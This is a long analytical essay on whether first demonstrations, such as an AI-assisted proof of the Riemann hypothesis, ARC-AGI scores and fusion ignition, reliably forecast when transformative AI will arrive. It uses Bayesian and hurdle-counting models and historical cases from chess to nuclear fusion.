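# Do milestone demonstrations forecast when transformative AI will arrive?

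## What a forecast from a milestone claims

People often forecast a technology's arrival from a single event. When someone first does something hard that had looked like the obstacle to a much bigger advance, observers conclude that the advance will follow soon. People have reasoned this way about aircraft, fusion power, computer chips and new medicines, and now do so about artificial intelligence, where officials, investors and laboratory heads all have plans that depend on the date.

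A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved it. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed it the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A week earlier, the pooled estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was about 2035 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

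Several commentators thought the proof had implications well beyond mathematics. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company reporting a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon, though the production line that made it might soon make one. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) inferred that the best systems may be able to start improving themselves "within months", because mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) carried the line "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Williams was less sure, suggesting that AI might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still "struggle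 to plan a wedding".

### The vocabulary

A *demonstration* is the first public or documented success at a task, under conditions its makers chose. Alpöge chose the problem, guided the model towards a simpler case that looked promising and, by his own account, could not keep up with it near the end. One success is weak evidence of *reliability*, which is how often a system succeeds when people repeat a task or vary it slightly. A demonstration becomes a *milestone* when somebody names it, before or after the event, as a marker of progress towards a larger goal. The *last hurdle* is the obstacle whose removal supposedly leaves only routine work before the technology arrives.

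AI researchers give weight to bare demonstrations. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked participants what evidence would considerably change their views. Coding ability came up eight times. "Existence proofs", meaning concrete demonstrations of autonomous research "even if not yet reliable or general", came up five times, and a measured gain in researchers' productivity came up three times.

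The larger goal is usually called artificial general intelligence or transformative AI. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though forecasters differ on the threshold. Some require AI that can do "most economically valuable work", while others require machines that equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term goes back to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, and part of its appeal, according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is that a system might have such effects without human-level abilities. AI could also reach human-level abilities without having such effects. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that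 a company could declare AGI under any definition without any consequences for businesses or policymakers. *Short timelines* are forecasts that put transformative AI within about five years of December 2026.

### Which arrival?

"Arrival" hides several different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, separated three stages:

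1. Capability existence: the first time a system with the capability exists anywhere, probably inside the company that built it.
2. Operational deployment: people have built the capability into widely used products or workflows, but broad social effects have not yet appeared.
3. Societal transformation onset: the capability begins to have measurable effects, at significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

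The Riemann proof belongs to the first stage. Alpöge used a model that Anthropic had not released, and so far even mathematicians find the result hard to use. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) put the proof's length at about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge has published no version in ordinary mathematical prose.

Two terms describe what happens between the stages. The *deployment lag* is the time from a demonstration to wide, dependable use, and *diffusion* is the spread of a working technology through its possible users. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Wording alone can also shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey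 of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a mid-2026 post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, divides the process differently and estimates how long each part takes. New research ideas take ten to twenty years, sometimes far longer, to reach solid laboratory demonstrations; he counts sixty years from early models of neurons to today's language models. Hype spreads much faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later nearly all the AI advertising he saw on them was about agents. Deployment at scale takes twenty years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy. Linux, for example, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. Reshaping an economy takes over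 fifty years of continuous deployment at scale. Brooks attributes bad predictions to confusing these time scales, above all to hearing of a research result and expecting the economy to change as fast as the hype spreads.

Brooks chose his own cases and did not look for technologies that moved faster, so his figures are an experienced engineer's rules of thumb. Sarma and colleagues cite a comparable gap for electricity in American factories, two to four decades from adoption to sector-wide productivity gains, but caution against applying it to AI. Cloud software can reach users almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million within two months), and a capable enough system might help to deploy itself. By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to hold back the transformation more than the pace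 of capabilities will. The two sides disagree about how likely an existing capability is to change the economy within a few years.

### The inference as a formula

Suppose a demonstration has just happened. Let q be the chance that the hurdle it cleared was the last one. Let F(t) be the chance of arrival within t years if it was, and G(t) the chance if it was not. Then

P(arrival within t) = q·F(t) + (1 − q)·G(t)

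This is the law of total probability, which weights the chance of arrival in each of two cases by the probability of that case and adds the results. If q = 0.3, F(5) = 0.5 and G(5) = 0.05, the chance of arrival within five years is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, or 18.5%. These inputs are illustrative, and changing one or two at a time shows what different people in the debate assume.

| Assumption | q | F(5) | G(5) | Chance within five years |
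|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 18.5% |
| The hurdle was certainly the last | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Deployment is slow | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Certainly the last, but deployment is slow | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Other hurdles remain but fall quickly | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 36% |

Treating a demonstration as proof that the last hurdle has been cleared means setting q to 1. The forecast is then still 50%, or 10% if Brooks is roughly right about deployment. Near-certainty also requires assuming that the remaining routine work will take almost no time.

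The last row represents the more careful argument for short timelines. Häggström's argument is that if AI can do AI research, it will help clear whatever hurdles remain, which raises G(5) without changing q. This does not depend on the Riemann hypothesis having been the last hurdle, so listing things AI still cannot do does not rebut it. A critic has to argue that AI will not help much with those particular things, or that the delay comes from something research cannot fix.

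Forecasters use the same identity for ordinary questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to "cruxes", intermediate questions whose answers should shift belief about a final one. Those cruxes resolve within a month, but we learn whether a hurdle was the last one only when the technology arrives or another hurdle appears, and neither has a set date. Until then, q is a judgement.

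All the terms must also refer to the same arrival. Pairing an F(5) for a capability existing in one company's data centre with a G(5) for a changed economy gives a meaningless number. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists what a dated forecast has to specify: a target, a quantity whose progress leads towards it, and a rule for when the threshold has been crossed. A single event cannot show progress in that quantity, because a rate of change requires at least two data points.

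### When a demonstration is evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a demonstration should move a forecast. The odds that transformative AI will arrive early, after the demonstration, equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the demonstration if AI arrives early divided by its probability if AI does not. Suppose a forecaster gives early arrival a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks the demonstration had a 60% chance of happening by now if arrival is early and a 20% chance if it is late. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the forecast rises to about 43%.

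If the demonstration was equally likely in both worlds, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 20%, however surprising the event. If the two chances were 6% and 2%, hardly anyone would have expected the event, but the answer would still be 43% because the ratio is still 3. The Riemann proof was a surprise. Superforecasters, people with strong records on such questions, had given only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems that includes Riemann, would be solved by the end of the year. They had badly misjudged AI in mathematics. Whether they had also misjudged its effect on the economy depends on how closely the two are linked.

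The disagreement over the proof is mostly about this ratio. One objection, which Häggström reports and mostly dismisses as "cope", is that a problem solved sooner than expected may simply have been easier than expected. If so, it would have been solved early in slow worlds too, and the ratio drops towards 1. Nate Soares, who shares Häggström's worries, accepted the point but replied that perhaps radically better AI algorithms are also easier to find than expected. His reply depends on progress in mathematics carrying over to AI research, and Yudkowsky argued that the methods should generalise to anything "you can definitely test". That is plausible for AI research, because a new training method can be scored much as a proof can be checked, although scoring takes far more computing. Much of the work in an economy can't be tested in either way.

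Yudkowsky has a better argument, which concerns selection. Picking out a famous problem after AI has solved it tells an observer little, because AI will solve at least one of the hundreds of famous problems in almost any world where it keeps improving. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written two months before the proof, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have accepted AI solving Millennium problems as "the time to panic".

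Bayes' rule supports him up to a point. Anyone who said in advance that an event would be a sign of early arrival should update when it happens. But a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a 20% forecast only to 43%, and the same forecaster should have lowered the forecast while the event had not happened. In the example, the absence of the demonstration should have lowered it to about 11%. The 43% and 11% forecasts, weighted by their chances of 28% and 72%, average to the original 20%, as they must.

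A high ratio is also a poor guide to which milestones are worth watching, because it leaves out how likely the event is to occur at all. Dai and colleagues score a question by its value of information, which is how much learning the answer would reduce uncertainty, averaged over both possible answers. They measure uncertainty as entropy, H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), which peaks at a probability of 50% and is zero at certainty. The milestone with chances of 60% and 20% scores about 0.084 bits. The one with 6% and 2% has the same ratio but scores about 0.006 bits, roughly fifteen times less.

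Good cruxes are hard to pick. Dai and colleagues had eight language models propose one for each of 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, then measured how far prices moved when the answer to each crux became known. The strongest models only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. The study did not test human experts, who might do better. But these market questions were settled fairly soon, which makes them a much easier setting than transformative AI.

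### Three tests of a reliable milestone

To do better than guess at these quantities, a forecaster needs a record of earlier demonstrations and what followed them. Forecasters should use a kind of milestone to predict an arrival date only if it passes three tests against that record.

A forecast from a milestone claims that arrival usually follows demonstrations of that kind. Testing this means counting all such demonstrations, including the ones that led nowhere. *Survivorship bias*, studying only the technologies that succeeded, makes almost any milestone look like a reliable predictor of arrival. For example, a history of transport that covers only what people now ride would leave out Hyperloop, and Brooks notes that every company formed to commercialise it has shut down.

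A forecast from a milestone relies on the lag between a demonstration and widespread use being predictable. If comparable technologies took eight to twelve years, a demonstration today is useful evidence about the late 2030s. If they took anywhere from three to sixty, the average lag can't be used to predict a date. The lag also depends on which event counts as the milestone. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, dates the point when people began to think such cars practical to 2007, and took his first ride in one in 2012. Driverless taxis were still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco in 2026, so the lag counted from these three dates is 39, 19 or 14 years so far.

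Forecasting from a milestone implies that the milestone makes the forecast better. The natural alternative is *trend extrapolation*, which extends a measured series of results instead of dating from one event. For AI the best-known series is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long skilled people need to do them. If the series already predicted the demonstration, the demonstration adds nothing to it. This comparison is hard to make in AI because the series contain little data. Costa audited 62 AI systems and found only seven with both a public estimate of training compute and a time horizon. One programme, run by the evaluation group METR, produced 52 of the audit's 71 substantive measurements.

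Nobody can apply these tests to transformative AI because it has not arrived, but they do apply to older technologies and to the narrower AI tasks that somebody once considered the final obstacle.

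## How a hurdle comes to be called the last: AI from chess to ARC

AI researchers have been naming such obstacles since the 1950s, and AI has now cleared four of the best known: chess, Go, conversation that passes for human, and a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. For each one, someone respected had suggested that success would bring something like general intelligence, or at least force people to say that machines think.

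The obstacle that currently stops a field tends to look like the last one, partly because it is the only one anybody can study. Researchers can't learn much about what a champion chess program would still be unable to do from a program that loses to beginners. In the early 1980s, extracting rules from human specialists looked like the main job in building expert systems, the programs that applied those rules. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that these programs broke down on slightly unusual cases because the specialists also relied on common sense, which they did not notice using and so never put into a rule.

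People also judge machines by what they know about people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn much else. The AI researcher François Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this reasoning fails for a chess program, whose skill comes from its programmers' intelligence. He concluded that skill at a task shows general intelligence only if the task consists of learning many new skills.

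### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for early optimism about AI, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the field's first critics, adopted it. Dreyfus, as quoted by Mitchell, defined it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI ever since their first programs, so any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Calling something a first step assumes that a last step exists and that the same path leads to it. Hubert Dreyfus thought that early success supports neither assumption, because there may be a serious problem further on that nobody has noticed.

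Mitchell's own version is milder than Dreyfus's. Dreyfus doubted that AI was making any progress towards general intelligence at all, while Mitchell says only that the field keeps advancing in fairly narrow areas and that the path to human-level AI is less clear. The first of her four fallacies is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Admirers called IBM's chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM used a similar phrase about its Watson system, and GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, was called a "step toward general intelligence".

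Calling a hurdle the last is the same mistake as calling an advance the first step. The last-hurdle claim takes more knowledge to justify, because it requires knowing the whole route and not just the direction.

Dreyfus and Mitchell also have their own candidate for the last hurdle. Both say that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense, which implies that common sense is the remaining difficulty. Anyone who believes this should expect a great deal to follow once a machine has common sense, but the first-step argument gives no reason to think this candidate is more likely to be right than the earlier ones.

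### Chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that solving the problem of computer chess would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking was possible or to narrow their concept of thinking. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, went further in 1958, suggesting that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. That year Newell and Simon also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *The Logic Theorist and its children* quotes another part of that forecast, which expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

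In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, nearly thirty years later than Newell and Simon had forecast. It won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could not talk about poetry or any other subject. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", explained why such a win showed little beyond chess. In a remark on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he said that chess programs capture some human chess-playing abilities but rely on the limited number of moves worth considering at each turn.

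Deep Blue had real but narrow consequences. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a blogger's reply to Mitchell, points out that programmers could then apply its techniques fairly easily to other problems that a computer can solve by searching through sequences of moves. No program had the range Hofstadter imagined for another quarter of a century, and the language models that eventually did drew little on Deep Blue.

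The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer did something clever, critics answered "that's not thinking". That is Shannon's second option, and it can look like moving the goalposts. But chess is also a problem for people who want to fix the goalposts in advance. Yudkowsky's best argument about the Riemann hypothesis was that people had named it as a warning sign beforehand. For decades, people had named chess beforehand too, including some of the most eminent researchers in the field. Naming a milestone early stops commentators from picking whichever event suits them, but it can't correct a mistaken theory of what the task requires.

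### Go and conversation

Within three months of Deep Blue's victory at chess, George Johnson proposed Go as the next test. He wrote in the *New York Times* in July 1997 that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was truly becoming as good as the real thing. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist he interviewed, thought this might take a hundred years. Go allows far more moves per turn than chess, so Deep Blue's kind of search cannot look far ahead, and strong players often say they choose moves by intuition. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than nineteen years after the article.

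DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied, in a passage Mitchell cites, that charades is much harder for a machine because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Mitchell argues that people rank difficulty badly because they barely notice the abilities their minds are best at.

The methods that succeeded at Go carried over to other problems more than those that had succeeded at chess. DeepMind soon produced MuZero, which learned Go, chess and Atari video games without being given the rules. Progress in language, however, came from a separate line of work, models that learn by predicting text. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet speculated that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, searches through possible lines of reasoning much as AlphaGo's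 successor AlphaZero searches through moves. If he was right, AlphaGo's methods did contribute to general reasoning, about eight years later and in combination with language models.

The test for conversation is older, dating from 1950, when Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. He expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

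In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test in Turing's form, with five-minute conversations. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, and judges picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. This came 25 years after the date Turing had predicted, and it changed little. Chatbots already had hundreds of millions of users, and people still contradicted anyone who said that machines think. AI researchers had long ago lost interest in the test, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* describes as expensive, subjective and impossible to automate. A machine can pass a five-minute test with fluent language and a plausible manner, even if it can't remember last week or learn a job.

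### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to avoid the trouble with chess. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a new rule, so stored knowledge should help little. Chollet suggested that a program that solved ARC at a human level could also learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally need human reasoning.

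Chollet's evidence was that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks. He called the idea highly speculative and compared it to Newell's hope in 1973 that progress at chess would lead to broad abilities. The comparison is apt, because both draw conclusions about machines from people. Chollet could reply that ARC, unlike chess, tests the learning of new skills. But *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argued that intelligence has components other than reasoning, so a model could solve ARC without human-level problem-solving.

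Scores on ARC rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 o3 scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but denied in the same post that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the puzzles, then released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and later ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games with no instructions, rules or stated goal.

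*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both from ARC Prize, report the scores for the later versions, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports those from the contests.

| Version | Released | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24.03% (2025 contest winner) | 91.25% (2026 contest winner) |
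| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% (leading models at release) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Chollet treats solving ARC as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, he argues that a true AGI would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. Failure is therefore evidence that a system is not AGI, and success removes only that objection. In the o3 post, he wrote that people will know AGI is here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single demonstration can meet that standard, because it covers every task anyone might think of.

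Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 turned out to be weaker evidence of AI's limits than they first seemed. In March 2026 The Decoder reported the creators' view that scores below 1% showed how far AI remained from human adaptability. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did badly at the benchmark's games. One of the two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long histories so that it could continue. Some of the gap between the model and human adaptability was therefore due to how the model was configured.

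The software around a model, called a harness, still makes a large difference to its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, but 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. As of early December 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with 81.2%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. ARC Prize plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether AI can produce new ideas as well as apply known ones.

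ARC has marked broader progress than chess did. ARC Prize (2025) credits the first version with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning models, which it considers as important as the invention of language models, and such models later produced the mathematical proofs of 2026. Chollet's original conjecture has held up less well. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That score is well below human level, so it does not refute the conjecture, but it suggests that much of the skill needed for the puzzles is separable from general ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the same leaderboard and attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices,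 with no single decisive component.

### Hurdles in series

A simple model shows how much unseen hurdles matter. Suppose researchers have just cleared the hurdle they could see, such as a game or energy gain in fusion, and k unseen ones remain. They meet these one at a time, and each takes m years on average. Suppose also that the time for each is exponentially distributed, so the chance of clearing it next month stays the same however long they have been trying.

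Averages add, so the expected wait is k·m. An exponentially distributed time with mean m has variance m², and the variances of independent times also add, so the total variance is k·m². The spread, or standard deviation, is the square root of that, m·√k.

| Unseen hurdles (k) | Average years each (m) | Expected wait | Spread | Chance of clearing all within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 years | 3 years | 81% |
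| 4 | 3 | 12 years | 6 years | 9% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 years | 2 years | 73% |

A forecaster who expects one more hurdle when there are four will be nine years too early on average. The mistake can't be detected at first, because work on the first hidden hurdle looks the same whether there is one or four. The previous section's q, the chance that the hurdle was the last, is the probability that k is zero.

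Forecasters do not know k, the number of hurdles that remain, and this uncertainty should widen the forecast. If k is equally likely to be one or four, and each hurdle takes three years on average, the expected wait is 7.5 years, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 years and a 45% chance of arrival within five years.

The last row of the table is the case for short timelines. If AI speeds up research enough to bring the average down from three years to one, four unseen hurdles would take only slightly longer than one at the slower pace. ARC's record fits this. The first version lasted about five years, the second less than two and the third a little over five months. If each hurdle took a third as long as the one before it, even an endless series would take only one and a half times as long as the first hurdle. Three intervals are weak evidence for such a pattern, though. ARC puzzles are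 also scored automatically, so developers can easily test thousands of attempts. Many of the obstacles between a capability and a changed economy have no automatic scoring.

### When the remaining hurdles are in view

Finding the first-step fallacy in an argument does not show that progress has stopped, or that the next success will be as narrow as the last. Mitchell's 2021 paper included conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. The blogger who replied to Mitchell accepted that the fallacy is real but objected to treating GPT-3 as nearly as narrow as a chess program. On his rough scale, chess scores 0.001%, GPT-3 about 1% and general intelligence 100%. He made up the numbers for illustration, but he is right that GPT-3 is far more general than a chess program. A single language model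 can write, translate, program and answer questions about law, and no chess program could be adapted to do any of that.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) make the most careful recent argument that few hurdles remain. They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score models on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Khoja and Hiscott then sort the remaining gaps by whether closing them would take ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models, or a paradigm shift like the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models.

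Almost everything fell into the first group. On a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, which suggested that known methods could fix the problem. Judging whether videos were physically plausible was a harder case, because the best models did barely better than chance, and Khoja and Hiscott relied on general progress to close the gap. The exception was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience over weeks or months. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, and Khoja and Hiscott thought it needed a standard breakthrough.

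Unlike the usual claim about a last hurdle, this one lists several gaps and gives a reason for each verdict. Seeing the gaps in advance also shortens the expected wait, because companies can work on all of them at once and the total time depends on the slowest. With four hurdles in progress, the first falls after m/4 years on average, the next after a further m/3, then m/2, then m. For m = 3, that comes to 6.25 years, compared with 12 if companies worked on them one at a time, and the chance of clearing all four within five years rises from 9% to 43%.

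The ARC results since then mostly support Khoja and Hiscott on engineering, since ordinary technical work produced large gains in both Frieder's system and OpenAI's two settings. The results also complicate the verdict on continual learning. Frieder's agent learns each ARC-AGI-3 game without any change to the underlying model, by recording confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files for later use. Khoja and Hiscott had called a similar reliance on a model's short-term memory a "capability contortion" that would not be practical over weeks or months. Files last longer than short-term memory, and they were enough for games that take hours, but it is still unclear whether they would be enough for a job that takes a year.

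The weak point is the list of ten abilities, which Khoja and Hiscott took from the study of human minds. It therefore covers the ways people differ from one another, and is less likely to include things that every competent adult does and no psychologist needs to test. Expert systems failed at such things. In terms of the model, Khoja and Hiscott have estimated m for the listed hurdles and set the number of unlisted ones to zero. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Any hurdle missing from the list would not affect that forecast but would still delay AI that could do most people's work.

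## Hurdles behind the hurdle: fusion and fission

Nobody knows how to measure the distance between an AI system and general intelligence. Fusion researchers, by contrast, have had a formula since 1955 for how hot and dense their fuel must be and how long it must stay that way, and they can list most of the engineering that has to follow. Forecasts of fusion power have still failed for seventy years. Fission, which splits heavy atomic nuclei rather than joining light ones, went from its first controlled demonstration to a bomb in under three years and to a power grid in under twelve.

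### The Lawson criterion

Most fusion projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only in extremely hot fuel, and hot fuel loses its heat quickly. In 1955 John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out how dense the fuel must be, and how long it must stay hot, for the reactions to make up for the energy used to heat it. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) explain the modern version of his criterion in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

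The neutron carries off about 80% of the energy and escapes. The helium nucleus stays behind and heats the fuel with its energy, E. Let n be the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature, τ the time the fuel holds its heat, and R the rate at which nuclei fuse at that temperature. Half the nuclei are deuterium and half tritium, so helium heats each cubic metre at a rate of (n²/4)·R·E. The fuel contains 3nT of heat and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ. Heating keeps up with this loss when

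n·τ ≥ 12T / (R·E)

Fuel that meets this condition stays hot without outside heating, a state called ignition. Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product, density × temperature × confinement time, which researchers use to compare machines. Allowing for heat lost as radiation, the triple product needed for ignition is at least 2.9 × 10²¹ (in nuclei per cubic metre × thousands of electronvolts × seconds), at about 160 million °C. Producing as much fusion energy as the fuel absorbs takes about a sixth of that triple product.

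Density and confinement time can trade off against each other. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines fuel with magnets, holds very thin fuel for seconds. Laser fusion crushes a tiny capsule to about a thousand times the density of a solid for some trillionths of a second. *Toward an Inertial Fusion Energy Future* (Ma 2023) gives a temperature of about 150 million °C for both methods. Temperature can't be traded like this, so a high triple product can mislead. The American tokamak TFTR holds the tokamak record for triple product because its fuel was exceptionally hot, but the Joint European Torus (JET) produced more fusion energy relative to the heating it used.

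### Three kinds of gain

People who say that a fusion experiment "produced more energy than it used" may mean any of several ratios:

- Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy that reaches the fuel or, in laser fusion, the target.
- Wall-plug gain is the fusion energy divided by the electricity that the machine takes from the grid.
- Engineering gain is the electricity that a power plant sells divided by the electricity it uses to keep itself running.

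If a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, as an ordinary steam plant does, Wurzel and Hsu's formula becomes

engineering gain = 0.4 × e × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

where e is the share of the plant's own electricity that becomes heating energy. For a future laser they expect e to be about 10%. The plant then needs a scientific gain of 24 merely to cover its own electricity. At a gain of 100 it sells about three units for every unit it uses, which is roughly what they think practical fusion power requires. Magnetic machines heat their fuel far more efficiently, so a gain of about 20 would do.

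A plant that sells electricity may still lose money. Wurzel and Hsu caution that energy gain is only one of three equally important conditions, along with the plant's economics and public acceptance. They also caution that the method with the best physics may not be the first to be widely used.

### Fast progress, then a thirty-year wait

The triple product has one of the best records of technical progress in any field. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists 2.0 × 10¹⁶ for the Soviet tokamak T-3 in 1969 and 7.9 × 10²⁰ for TFTR in 1995. That is a 40,000-fold rise in 26 years, or a doubling about every 20 months. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1995 would have expected fusion to reach the ignition threshold in about 1998.

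No tokamak had beaten TFTR's figure by August 2025. The best scientific gain in a tokamak also dates from the 1990s. In 1997, JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.63. JET later released more fusion energy in single experiments, 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, but at gains of only 0.33 and 0.37. By then its operators wanted longer pulses and practice for ITER rather than records. ITER is a much larger international tokamak in France, which Wurzel and Hsu expect to reach its main results in 2039.

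Laser fusion followed a different course. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had a scientific gain of about 0.01 in 2013 and still only 0.09 in February 2021. That August it reached about 0.7. The gain rose suddenly because of how ignition works. Heating and cooling compete inside the capsule, and once heating gets slightly ahead, the hotter fuel fuses faster and heats itself further. NIF's designers expected the August shot to produce about four times February's yield, and it produced eight times as much.

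### The December 2022 shot

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility's 192 laser beams delivered 2.05 MJ to a small metal can. The can turned the laser light into X-rays, which crushed a peppercorn-sized capsule of fuel, and fusion released about 3.15 MJ. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to produce more energy than its heating supplied. According to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022), the laser drew some 300 MJ from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used.

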